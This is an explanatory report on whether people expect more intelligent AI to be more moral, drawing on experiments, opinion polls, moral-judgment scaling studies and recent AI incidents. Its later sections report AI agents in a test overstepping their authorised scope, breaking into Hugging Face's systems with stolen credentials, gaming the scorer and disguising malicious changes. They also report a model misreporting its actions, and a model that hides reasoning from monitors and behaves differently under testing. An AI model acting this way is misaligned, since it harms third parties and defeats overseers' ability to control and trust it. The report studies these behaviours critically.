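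Good reasoning could also count against a machine if people find it cold. A utilitarian decision aims for the best overall outcome, even if it harms someone, while a deontological decision follows moral rules, such as a rule against killing. Meincke and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Dietvorst and Bartels, whose title says that consumers object to algorithms making moral trade-offs because algorithms decide by consequences. Laakasuo and colleagues cite research in which people saw medical robots as competent and trustworthy in their "cold rational decision-making", but as less warm and less morally responsible than humans.

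People don't always want an AI to save the greater number. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes a study of rescues at sea in which people condemned a robot for saving two people over one innocent victim when the two had caused the accident while drunk. They accepted either choice from a human lifeguard.

In the paper's own main experiment, the agent's appearance also mattered. The 624 participants judged decisions in harsher dilemmas than the mine train, such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. They condemned creepy-looking robots more than they did a human or a pleasant-looking robot when the decision was utilitarian, but approved of the creepy robots more when it was deontological. Averaged over both kinds of decision, appearance made no significant difference, although participants had first rated the human as more moral than any of the robots.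 They could evidently think less of an agent's character without judging its decisions more harshly overall.

Other results go against the idea that people generally distrust a machine that weighs outcomes. In the mine-train experiment, people supported the utilitarian choice at least as strongly for the robot as for the repairman. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao that found a small effect in the opposite direction. In their experiment, 447 people in China chatted with a bot about stress for about six minutes. The bot was either warm, with emojis and expressions of care, or formal and efficient. It then gave a utilitarian or a deontological answer to a moral dilemma.

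Participants thought the bot had slightly more moral emotion, meaning concern and sympathy for others, if it accepted harm to one person to save more. Zhang suggests that they saw this as concern for saving lives, not as cold calculation. Whether the bot's manner was warm or formal made little difference by itself. But people tended to trust the warm bot more when no lives were at stake, and when lives were at stake they credited the formal bot with more moral emotion, especially if it gave the utilitarian answer. Most participants were young, urban and well educated, so the pattern may not hold for other groups.

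These studies used different dilemmas, machines and countries, and no simple rule fits all of them. People seem most likely to object when a machine's calculation leads it to override somebody's wishes or treat an innocent person unfairly, and least likely when it just saves more lives. This is a guess, since none of the experiments compared these cases directly.

### Whether good answers earn trust in motives

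None of these experiments tested whether impressive moral reasoning makes people think an AI means well. Aharoni and colleagues asked whether the author was trustworthy and a better person, but their participants thought the author was human. Meincke and colleagues told some participants which advice came from an AI, but asked only how useful the advice was and which they preferred. Zhang and Zhao measured how benevolent and honest people thought a chatbot was, but they varied its manner and its moral position, not how well it reasoned.

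The Malaysian survey by Liew and colleagues, which linked perceived intelligence with perceived morality, also measured trust. After controlling for people's other perceptions, how much they trusted chatbots did not significantly predict how moral they thought chatbots were. This is only weak evidence that trust and moral regard are less closely connected than one would expect, as the survey measured trust with a single question about confidence in chatbots generally.

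A direct test would give all participants advice they know comes from an AI, and randomly vary whether the reasoning is excellent or poor while keeping the recommendation, length and tone the same. Participants would then say how useful the advice is and, separately, how much the AI cares about avoiding harm and whether it would follow its own advice if doing so got in the way of its goal. If excellent reasoning raised only the usefulness rating, people would be judging the advice separately from the AI's character. If it raised all three ratings, they would be treating good reasoning as evidence of good character.

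Taking that far would be a mistake, because a language model can learn to write a good moral explanation from the millions people have already written. Aharoni and colleagues worry that such a system may produce what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, persuasion without regard for the truth. They fear people will accept harmful guidance because it sounds right.

People can also come to rely on an AI's advice without first deciding that it is good. In the Malaysian survey, 407 of the 758 respondents used chatbots for personal advice, while 610 said they were at most moderately confident in them. The two groups must overlap by at least

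407 + 610 − 758 = 259 people.

At least a third of all respondents took personal problems, though not necessarily moral ones, to a chatbot they did not fully trust.

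## Surveys of what the public expects of advanced AI

Most Americans have little or no trust in AI to make ethical decisions. When YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 US adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April, 23% said they trusted it a great deal or a fair amount, 64% said not much or not at all, and 13% were not sure.

Vignette experiments measure how much describing an imaginary AI as more intelligent raises people's ratings of it. They can't estimate how many people would trust the system, because their participants are not a representative sample and an average of 3.5 on a seven-point scale doesn't show how many would trust it. Pollsters weight their samples to resemble the adult population, so they can estimate how many people have confidence in AI, but they seldom find out why those people have it.

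### Trust in AI's ethical decisions

The people YouGov polled were about twice as likely to trust AI to provide accurate information (47%) as to make ethical decisions (23%). Trust in AI to come up with original ideas (38%) and make unbiased decisions (32%) fell in between. In a February poll for *The Economist*, YouGov (2026) found that 35% trusted AI in general at least a fair amount and 58% did not. Participants in the OmegaAI experiments made a similar distinction, rating an AI as more intelligent than a human but less moral.

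The wording of the question changes the figures a great deal. In another poll for *The Economist*, from 29 May to 1 June, YouGov (2026) asked 1,604 people whether they trusted AI to make ethical decisions. Only 7% said yes, while 75% said no and 17% were not sure. Trust is unlikely to have fallen by two-thirds in the two months since the earlier poll, in which 18% chose "a fair amount" and 5% "a great deal". People with a fair amount of trust have no obvious answer to a yes-or-no question, and the 7% who said yes is close to the 5% who had chosen "a great deal". Depending on the wording, between 7% and 23% of Americans trust AI's ethical decisions, and a clear majority do not.

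People who don't expect a more intelligent AI to be more moral may think that AI doesn't know right from wrong, that it doesn't care, or that nobody should leave moral decisions to a machine. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked about the first possibility in an October 2025 survey of 2,519 US adults. The survey covered generative AI, which creates text, images or music. 20% agreed that it can distinguish right from wrong, and 56% disagreed. Most of the public therefore doubts that today's systems have moral competence, which even defenders of the orthogonality thesis expect a superintelligence to have.

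Yet 65% of the same respondents agreed that generative AI should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions. The two groups must overlap by at least

65.3 + 55.6 − 100 = 20.9%.

At least a fifth of respondents would hold a system responsible even though they don't think it can tell right from wrong. Some may have meant that its makers should pay for the damage. Others may have a looser idea of moral agency than most philosophers do.

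People may also doubt that AI can care about anyone. In the May and June poll, 83% agreed with a statement that AI feels neither joy nor pain and "does not know from within what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean". If these respondents think caring requires feelings, they would not expect a more intelligent AI without feelings to be any kinder. But the statement combines several claims, and YouGov did not ask whether an AI without feelings could still be good.

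### Whether people expect AI's ethics to improve

None of these polls asked directly whether a smarter AI would share human values or pursue goals of its own. YouGov came closest in its spring survey, which asked people to compare AI with professionals at 22 tasks, now and a decade from now. Each respondent was asked about 15 of the tasks, chosen at random. For some of the 22 tasks, the table gives the percentage who said AI was, or would be, better than people.

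| Task | Better now | Better in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Predicting weather patterns | 33% | 40% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Judging court cases | 10% | 13% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 13% |

Few respondents expected AI to become a better ethical decision-maker than a professional. The share who rated it worse hardly changed, from 58% for today to 56% for a decade from now. For both dates, 36% chose "much worse" for ethical decisions, more than for any other task.

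Respondents didn't expect much improvement in anything, so this is weak evidence that the public does not expect morality to rise with intelligence. Averaged over all 22 tasks, the share who said "better" rose by about 4 percentage points, compared with 3 points for ethical decisions. People who don't expect AI to become much more intelligent have no reason to expect it to become more moral, even if they think morality rises with intelligence. YouGov would need to check whether the respondents who expected the largest gains in other tasks also expected gains in ethics, which can't be determined from its published totals.

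Other research also suggests that the public expects slow progress. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of data on AI, describes a forecasting survey in which the public and AI experts agreed on only 9% of questions about future capabilities. Where they disagreed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time.

An older survey, *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), covered only existing systems. It asked 1,099 US adults to what extent large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have each of 14 capacities, including upholding human values, deciding their own goals and seeking power. The researchers then used factor analysis, which sorted the capacities into groups and gave each capacity a loading on each group. A loading near 1 means that answers about the capacity closely followed the group's common pattern, and a loading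 near 0 means that they did not.

| Capacity | Loading on first group | Loading on second group |
|---|---|---|
| Being rational | 0.85 | −0.02 |
| Thinking analytically | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Understanding human values | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Upholding human values | 0.73 | −0.02 |
| Deciding their own goals | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| Seeking power | −0.11 | 0.86 |

People who thought language models were more rational also tended to think that the models upheld human values. They treated understanding those values and upholding them as much the same thing. Similarly, participants in one of the OmegaAI experiments gave a highly intelligent AI nearly equal scores for moral competence and moral motivation. People grouped a language model's pursuit of its own goals with power-seeking, separately from these other traits, so those who thought a model was rational did not necessarily think it wanted power.

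The pattern resembles the inference from intelligence to morality, but it is only a correlation. "Being friendly with humans" also belonged to the first group, so some respondents may have liked chatbots and agreed with every favourable description of them. People who attributed more mental capacities to language models also tended to see less risk of human extinction from AI. This could be because people see a machine with a mind as safer, or because those who fear AI are reluctant to think it has a mind.

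### Superintelligence, bans and safety rules

Most Americans say they don't want anyone to build an AI smarter than humans, at least for now. The earliest detailed evidence comes from the Sentience Institute's AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports its first three waves, one from late 2021 and two from 2023, with 3,500 respondents in total. In 2023, 63% supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI. Support for legal rights for sentient AI was 38% in 2023, about the same as the 37% in 2021.

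People can consistently support both a ban and legal rights. A person might oppose creating machines that can suffer but want the law to protect any that are created. The two questions also measure different judgments, since legal rights concern an AI's moral status, while a ban on smarter-than-human AI may reflect fear of what it would do. The survey is ongoing, but these figures predate most of the systems people now use.

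The 63% may also overstate support among all adults. In their report on the last of the three waves, Pauketat and colleagues calculated agreement only among respondents who had an opinion. If Anthis and colleagues did the same for the proposed ban, the figure excludes undecided respondents.

Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters that the institute, which produces research and polling for policymakers, conducted on 10 and 11 June. It offered respondents pairs of policies:

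- A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's beat no regulation by 63% to 17%.
- Mandatory safety and security standards beat the same ban by 66% to 21%.
- Mandatory standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%.

Support for the ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no rules to strict standards. Many people who back a ban in an opinion poll may therefore just want somebody to control the technology. The question probably made the standards more attractive by saying they would stop people from using AI to create biological weapons and stop AI from evading human control. It also assumed that the standards would work.

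The institute also asked voters whether they agreed with a statement that its report summarises as "companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control". About 82% agreed and 8% disagreed. These figures don't show how many voters expect such an AI to have bad goals. Someone who expects a superintelligent AI to be kind could still want companies to demonstrate control first, just as an airline passenger can think the pilot is probably competent and still want the airline to check.

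An advocacy group found less support for waiting when it offered more than two answers. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 US adults by the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce extreme risks from technology. The institute ran the survey in autumn 2025 and first explained terms such as "superhuman AI" to respondents. Sixty-four percent said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted developers to build it "as quickly as possible".

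The institute describes that 5% as the only supporters of the status quo. This goes too far, because a person could be content with the current pace of development without wanting companies to go as fast as they can. The two answers also add up to only 69%, so nearly a third of respondents chose neither.

Many people who don't trust AI to make ethical decisions also don't think a superintelligence would be certain to kill everyone. In the May and June poll for *The Economist*, 22% agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, "everyone on earth will die", while 50% disagreed and 28% were not sure. Since 75% said they did not trust AI to make ethical decisions, at least 25% of respondents must have both distrusted it and rejected the statement. Those who rejected it may still be seriously alarmed, because even someone who thinks a superintelligence has a one-in-four chance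 of killing everybody ought to disagree with such an absolute statement.

### Companies, misuse and the AI itself

People who distrust AI may be thinking of the companies that make it, the criminals who could use it or the system's own behaviour. Pollsters usually ask about only one of these, or about several at once.

Many Americans think AI companies have both selfish and worthy aims. In May, CBS News (2026) asked what AI companies and developers were trying to achieve by encouraging people to use AI. Of the respondents, 78% said they were trying to give themselves more power, 78% to replace human workers, 71% to make scientific and medical advances, and 68% to make tasks easier. At least 49% must therefore have chosen both power and scientific advances. Someone who believes both could expect developers to make an AI more helpful without expecting them to put the public's interests before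 their own.

People still trust technology companies more than they trust AI. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), a survey of 2,177 people in February and March, found that 47% trusted technology companies at least somewhat to use technology responsibly and 46% did not. About a month later, half as many trusted AI to make ethical decisions. The comparison is rough because the question about companies covered every kind of technology. When Pew asked specifically about AI in an April 2025 study cited by the Future of Life Institute, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. By September 2026, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

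Eom and colleagues provide the best comparison because they used the same scale to ask the same people about developers' intentions and the AI's abilities.

| Generative AI systems… | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| are designed to operate with the public's best interest | 29% | 42% |
| can make the right decisions without human supervision | 22% | 53% |
| can distinguish right from wrong | 20% | 56% |
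| can only do what humans tell them to do | 42% | 33% |

More people doubted the AI's moral abilities than doubted that its designers had the public in mind, so distrust of companies is unlikely to fully explain the low confidence in AI's ethics. However, the 42% who think generative AI can only do what humans tell it to do may not distinguish sharply between doubts about the AI and doubts about its designers, because a machine that only follows orders has the goals of whoever gives them.

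Misuse is the hardest to isolate. In an October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% of respondents saw a high risk of "AI hacking secure computer systems" when asked about the risks of AI's growth. They could have been imagining a criminal using AI, an AI acting alone, or both. The AI Policy Institute's description of mandatory standards also mixed the two, because it covered both biological weapons, which people would have to misuse AI to make, and AI that evades human control.

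The more common fears in the ABC poll could come true even if AI had no bad motives. About 65% of respondents saw a high risk that AI will eliminate many jobs, and 62% saw a high risk that people will lose the ability to make their own decisions without it, while 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. An obedient and considerate AI could still put translators out of work, so answers to general questions about whether AI is good or bad for society are a poor guide to what people think of its character.

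Young adults illustrate the difference, because they seem to expect worse consequences from AI while thinking slightly better of its judgment. In the same poll, 65% of people under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports surveys of a panel of US adults, found that in June and July 47% of those under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Yet in a July poll reported in YouGov's *Plus polling on AI, military spending, nuclear energy, and nuclear weapons* (2026), 22% of people under 30 trusted AI to make ethical decisions, compared with 11% of the public as a whole.

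The AI Policy Institute found the opposite pattern for concern, which rose from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those 65 and over. It asked likely voters from online opt-in panels whether they were more excited about AI's growth or more concerned about its risks. The difference in question or in sample might explain the contradiction, so any claim about which generation most fears AI needs to specify the question.

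### Public opinion in other countries

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI, so their answers are a poor guide to the rest of the world. The AI Index reports an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in March and April 2025. On average, 59% said products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier, and 52% said these products made them nervous. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited, while those in North America and Europe tended to be less excited and more nervous. The British had become more positive by 5 percentage points since 2022 but were still less positive than people in parts of Asia.

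Trust in regulators also varies widely between countries. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with an average of 54% and a high of 81% in Singapore. People who expect a competent regulator to supervise AI may feel comfortable with it even if they don't believe the AI is well-intentioned. Singaporeans' optimism about AI could therefore reflect trust in their government more than trust in AI itself.

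The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries and found that 53% of employees trusted AI for work. In most North American and European countries, the figure was between 40% and 48%. The online sample overrepresented young, urban and educated people in some poorer countries, although the researchers say the differences between countries remain after controlling for age and education.

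These international questions are about benefits, nervousness, governments and usefulness at work, not whether an AI is moral, so they can't show whether people in Indonesia think better of an AI's character than Americans do. They also don't show how the British public as a whole would answer YouGov's question about ethical decisions, which matters because all the participants in Myers and Everett's experiments were British.

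### Opinion after the incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Public opinion was already unfavourable and has changed surprisingly little since the first disclosures in July.

Earlier surveys provide a baseline. In late June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited. The figures were 50% and 10% a year earlier. The Annenberg panel surveyed many of the same people in February and March and again between 16 June and 19 July, almost entirely before the news. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate it went from 65% to 68%. Neither change was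 statistically significant. Opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% to 61% over the same period, so the survey could detect a change in opinion.

YouGov asked the same two questions for *The Economist* before and after the first disclosures:

| Answer | 29 May to 1 June | 25 to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI to make ethical decisions | 7% | 11% |
| Do not trust it to do so | 75% | 73% |
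| AI is advancing too quickly | 65% | 63% |

Trust in AI's ethics rose from 7% to 11%. The rise is probably a little more than sampling error would produce, but it could easily have nothing to do with the news. Many respondents may not have heard about the hacking by late July, since the detailed reports appeared later.

Public opinion of AI may have worsened slightly by the autumn. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the question first appeared in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, so a three-point rise could be due to chance. Even if opinion did change, that would not show that the hacking caused it, because the rise also followed other news about AI. A researcher had publicly left Anthropic, saying that AI might wipe out humanity, and 69% of respondents had followed reports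 that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

Demand for slower development was strong but not new. In September, 55% told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing down would be good and 13% that it would be bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. By October, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). YouGov had found almost the same share in the spring, before any of the disclosures.

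Differences in how many people give an opinion can make confidence in AI appear to have collapsed between polls. Half of the people in September's Reuters/Ipsos poll were unsure or gave no answer, while almost everyone in October's ABC poll chose between good and bad. The share of Americans with a negative view of AI's effect on society was therefore higher in the ABC poll, at 57% compared with 39%, but so was the share with a positive view. In the ABC poll, 42% said AI was good for society, while only 11% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll called its impact positive.

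The longer trend is less clear. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes towards AI have worsened this year after improving for two years, with the largest change among young adults. Pew's figures, however, barely changed between the summers of 2025 and 2026. Gallup asked about AI's overall impact, its effect on jobs and how businesses use it, so its result may reflect views about work more than trust in AI.

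### How low confidence fits with rising ratings

Most people can distrust an AI's ethics even if greater intelligence makes it seem more moral. In the experiment with an autonomous general intelligence, the average morality rating rose from 2.68 to 3.12 out of 7. If the ratings followed a bell curve with an assumed standard deviation of 1.4, and a rating of 5 or more counted as confidence in the AI's morality, the share of confident participants would rise from about 5% to about 9%. A poll of the same people afterwards would still show that about nine in ten lacked confidence in the AI.

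The respondents were also judging today's AI, not a more intelligent one. In the May and June poll, only 17% thought that AI could currently think and reason better than humans, while 43% thought it was worse. If people infer morality from intelligence, this low opinion of AI's reasoning should make them doubt its ethics too. The surveys are therefore compatible with people making that inference, but don't confirm that they do.

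However, people do not always have a low opinion of AI's intelligence. When YouGov asked Americans to compare AI's thinking with that of 13 well-known people and themselves, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was the only one of the 14 whom more people rated above AI than below it. Respondents might compare AI with an expert when the question is about "humans", and with someone less impressive when it is about a particular politician. But since they ranked AI above so many individuals, including themselves, it is harder to explain their distrust of its ethics solely by a low opinion of its intelligence.

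The surveys also asked different questions. Myers and Everett asked how moral OmegaAI was, while YouGov asked whether people trust AI to make ethical decisions. A patient might think an AI is fairly considerate and still want a doctor to decide whether to end treatment, because a doctor can be held responsible for the decision. The vignettes also didn't mention the companies, lost jobs and hacking that many poll respondents probably had in mind.

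Pollsters could connect the two kinds of evidence by adding an experiment to a national survey. A random half of the respondents would read about an AI that had become far more intelligent than any human, and the other half about an AI of ordinary ability. Everyone would then say whether they expected the AI to share human values or pursue its own goals, and how much they trusted its makers. The first group's answers would show how many people have confidence in a superintelligent AI, and the difference between the groups would show how much of that confidence comes from its intelligence.

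## Whether more capable systems have in fact behaved better

More capable language models tend to agree more closely with people's moral judgments, but their behaviour has not steadily improved. Knowing what people consider right, wanting to do right, and following instructions are different things. Researchers have tested the knowledge by comparing the moral judgments of dozens of models with those of humans. Recent incidents and safety tests mostly show whether a system stayed within its instructions. Evidence about an AI's motives is indirect because nobody can measure them reliably.

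### How closely models match human judgments

The largest comparisons use the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars that cannot avoid an accident. Participants in 233 countries made 40 million choices about whom the car should spare. Their answers show how much weight people give to nine factors, such as age, the number of lives at stake and whether a pedestrian is crossing legally. The weight for age is about 0.5, meaning people were about 50 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than elderly ones.

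Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, put these dilemmas to 75 versions of language models. He measured agreement as follows:

1. Each model chose between two outcomes in 5,000 or 10,000 randomly generated dilemmas.
2. He calculated how much weight the model gave to each of the nine factors.
3. He subtracted the human weight from the model's weight for each factor, squared the nine differences, added them up and took the square root.

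The result is a distance, where 0 would mean that the model weighs every factor exactly as people do on average.

Larger models' judgments were closer to those of humans. Takemoto measured size by the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training, which ranged from 270 million to about a trillion. The correlation between size and distance from human judgments was −0.73, and size accounted for about half of the variation between models. A model with ten times as many parameters was typically about 21% closer to human judgments, so halving the distance took a model about a thousand times as large.

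Models that write out their reasoning before answering were also closer to humans, especially the small ones. Takemoto's estimates imply that reasoning reduced their distance from humans by about 30% for a model with a billion parameters, 9% for one with 100 billion, and not at all for one with about 550 billion.

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), an earlier study of 52 models, found a weaker correlation of −0.54. It covered only open models, whose developers publish their size. The two studies share an author, a method and human data, so they do not independently confirm each other.

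The earlier study also found many exceptions. In most of the pairs below, the larger or newer model was further from human judgments.

| Model | Distance | Larger or newer model | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 1.6 | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 1.2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 1.5 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.8 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1.6 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 1.1 | Gemma 2, 2 billion | 2.0 |
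| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.9–1.0 | Claude 3 Opus | 1.2 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 0.6 | GPT-4o | 0.9–1.0 |

### What a smaller distance means

Part of the improvement with size may come from small models failing to understand the question. A model that answered by tossing a coin would give every factor a weight of zero. Using the lowest of the rounded human weights that bin Ahmad and Takemoto report, and leaving out the one for swerving, its distance would be at least

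√(0.5² + 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.6² + 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 1.1.

Several of the small models did worse than that. When a 70-billion-parameter model scores 0.7 and a tiny one scores 1.5, the larger model may mainly be better at reading the dilemma and answering consistently.

A small distance is also not the same as good judgment. People in the Moral Machine favoured the young over the old, the fit over the unfit and those of high status over those of low status. Germany's ethics code for automated driving calls for equal treatment regardless of such characteristics. Imagine a model that ignored age, gender, fitness and status but matched people perfectly on everything else. Its distance would be

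√(0.5² + 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.62,

about the same as that of the closest real model in the earlier study. The measure can't distinguish a principled refusal to rank people from an error of the same size.

Claude 3 Opus matched human choices no better than a coin toss, but its answers were far from random. It strongly preferred to save humans over animals and, unlike most participants, tended to save less fit people and those of lower status. Some people would call that a moral improvement. GPT-4 was much closer to humans overall but far more rigid. It almost always saved the larger group, while people did so less consistently.

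The distance reflects at most a model's stated preferences, and perhaps only its knowledge of norms. The models chose between "Case 1" and "Case 2", and their choices had no consequences. A model could score well by predicting what most people would choose, just as the psychopath Myers and Everett imagine can report other people's moral views without sharing them.

### How training affects the comparison

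Even a strong correlation between capability and good behaviour would not show that intelligence produced the values. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and give answers that people approve of. The companies that can afford the largest models can usually also afford more of this further training. Capability and good behaviour could therefore rise together without one causing the other, which is consistent with the orthogonality thesis.

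Takemoto tried to separate size from improvements in training by including each model's release date in his analysis. The date made no difference, which he takes as a sign that better training over time contributed little beyond size. This is weak evidence, as he partly acknowledges, because 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025. Release date also doesn't measure how much safety training a model received, which may differ greatly between models released on the same day.

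He has a better argument for the effect of size. Larger models tended to be closer to humans within each main family, where models usually have similar training. Developers are also unlikely to have trained their models on whom a car should run over, which is one reason he chose these dilemmas. Larger models may therefore learn more about what people think from their training text. But they could also benefit more from the same safety training, in which case both size and training would be necessary.

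Testing models without the second stage of training would help to settle this, but Takemoto mostly left them out because they often answer questions unreliably. Such a model has learned to continue whatever text it receives, so it may continue a threat as readily as a sermon. Because its replies depend heavily on the preceding text, it makes little sense to ask whether the model is good.

People can also undo safety training. Anyone with a copy of an open model can train it a little further until it stops refusing harmful requests, usually without much loss of ability. The altered model may write a fraudulent email as skilfully as a legitimate one, and may still explain accurately why fraud is wrong. For testing, developers also keep "helpful-only" versions of their models that have not learned to refuse.

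If intelligence were enough for good conduct, the models should have kept behaving well after the training was removed. However, refusing a request is closer to obeying a developer's rules than to caring about the victim, so these cases are weak evidence about motives. They also don't rule out that capability helps. A more capable model might need fewer examples to learn good behaviour, or apply what it has learned more sensibly to a new situation.

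### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let three researchers, two of them from the AI evaluation organisation METR, spend six days examining the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that recognised they were doing something they should not and usually went ahead anyway.

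The test asked each agent to break into a practice program using one specified weakness. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most seem to have been looking for information about how the test was scored, so they could pass without solving the task.

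The agents showed considerable knowledge of norms in their written reasoning. One noted that "the user only authorizes target server", not Hugging Face's systems. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few showed restraint. One refused to take part, and another avoided shutting down Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. When an agent proposed emailing a researcher to get access to data, a second agent objected that this would be manipulative, and the first dropped the idea.

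These scruples rarely changed what the agents did. METR found only three to six cases in about 1,300 transcripts where an agent considered alerting a human, and none where it tried to do so. The incident is mainly evidence of disobedience, because the agents had clear instructions about which weakness to use. It is also evidence of dishonesty, because many tried to mislead the automated scorer and some disguised malicious changes to Hugging Face's files as routine tests.

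The agents' motives are harder to judge. Agents often helped one another to their own disadvantage. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and a few described this as altruistic. One question Myers and Everett used to measure moral motivation was about motivation to help others, and these agents could defensibly have been given a high score on it. But they were helping other agents that were trying to cheat, and Hugging Face was harmed as a result. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in some situations, which might explain their behaviour without any concern for their peers.

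METR's finding about ethical hesitation comes partly from scans of only 10 to 30 transcripts. The researchers relied heavily on AI to read the material, mostly a model that had taken part in the attack. They did not investigate how training had led to the behaviour. About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, which METR understood was not a helpful-only version.

The incident shows that a system can be capable enough to recognise that an action is wrong and still carry it out with great skill. It can't show that greater capability made the agents' motives worse, because nobody gave a less capable model the same opportunity. An older model might have been just as willing to attack Hugging Face but unable to do it.

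### A better-behaved model and its shelved successor

The evidence on how OpenAI's next models behave conflicts. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and says in its safety overview that the model is better aligned, meaning it behaves more as its developers intend, than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July attack. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra was better at respecting security boundaries and staying within the scope of its tasks.

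On this evidence a more capable model also behaved better, but OpenAI credits the improvement to changes in training, including the text the model learned from and how the company graded its behaviour. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks, partly to strengthen the training meant to keep it aligned. This fits the view that good behaviour depends on deliberate work.

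Later that month OpenAI shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had designed to handle more complex tasks with less human help. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond what it was authorised to do without checking first.

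According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the new model had improved in one respect, as it was less likely to give up on hard tasks. Such persistence is useful for a difficult calculation but harmful when the obstacle is a rule. OpenAI also described the main model in the July attack as highly persistent. The same training might have made GPT-6.1 Astra both more determined and less obedient, though neither article gives enough detail to test this.

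These findings are about whether models obey instructions and report honestly. A model might overstep its instructions because it has a harmful goal, is too eager to finish the job, or has misjudged what the user would want. An inaccurate report could be an attempt to deceive or a mistake, although OpenAI described the behaviour as deceptive.

Shelving the model also affects what the public sees. If companies release the models that pass their tests and hold back those that fail, released models will show a closer link between capability and good conduct than training produces. Someone who has used every public version of ChatGPT could accurately report that it keeps getting better behaved, even though a version that behaved worse was held back.

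Good test results may also be misleading. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that Astra is much harder to monitor than earlier models and can alter its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. It is also unusually aware of when it is being tested, which raises the concern that it behaves well to pass. A less capable model would be worse at recognising a test, so test comparisons could favour the more capable model even if it behaved no better elsewhere.

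### Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a system card describing how it tested each major release. The cards contain some of the best evidence for the public's expectation that a more intelligent AI will be more moral, and some reasons to doubt it.

Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment. Anthropic reports that it was less likely to take risky actions on its own initiative, flatter users or make things up. It still fell short of the company's more capable Opus and Mythos models. The more capable models behaved better in this comparison, as participants in the OmegaAI experiments would have predicted. But Sonnet 5 was slightly more likely than Sonnet 4.6 to follow harmful instructions from the business deploying it.

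The pattern weakens among the most capable models. Anthropic describes the behaviour of Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Mythos 5 did get the best result yet on an outside test of resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the AI reads. But that test measures whether a model obeys the right person, so the result doesn't show that Mythos 5 has better motives.

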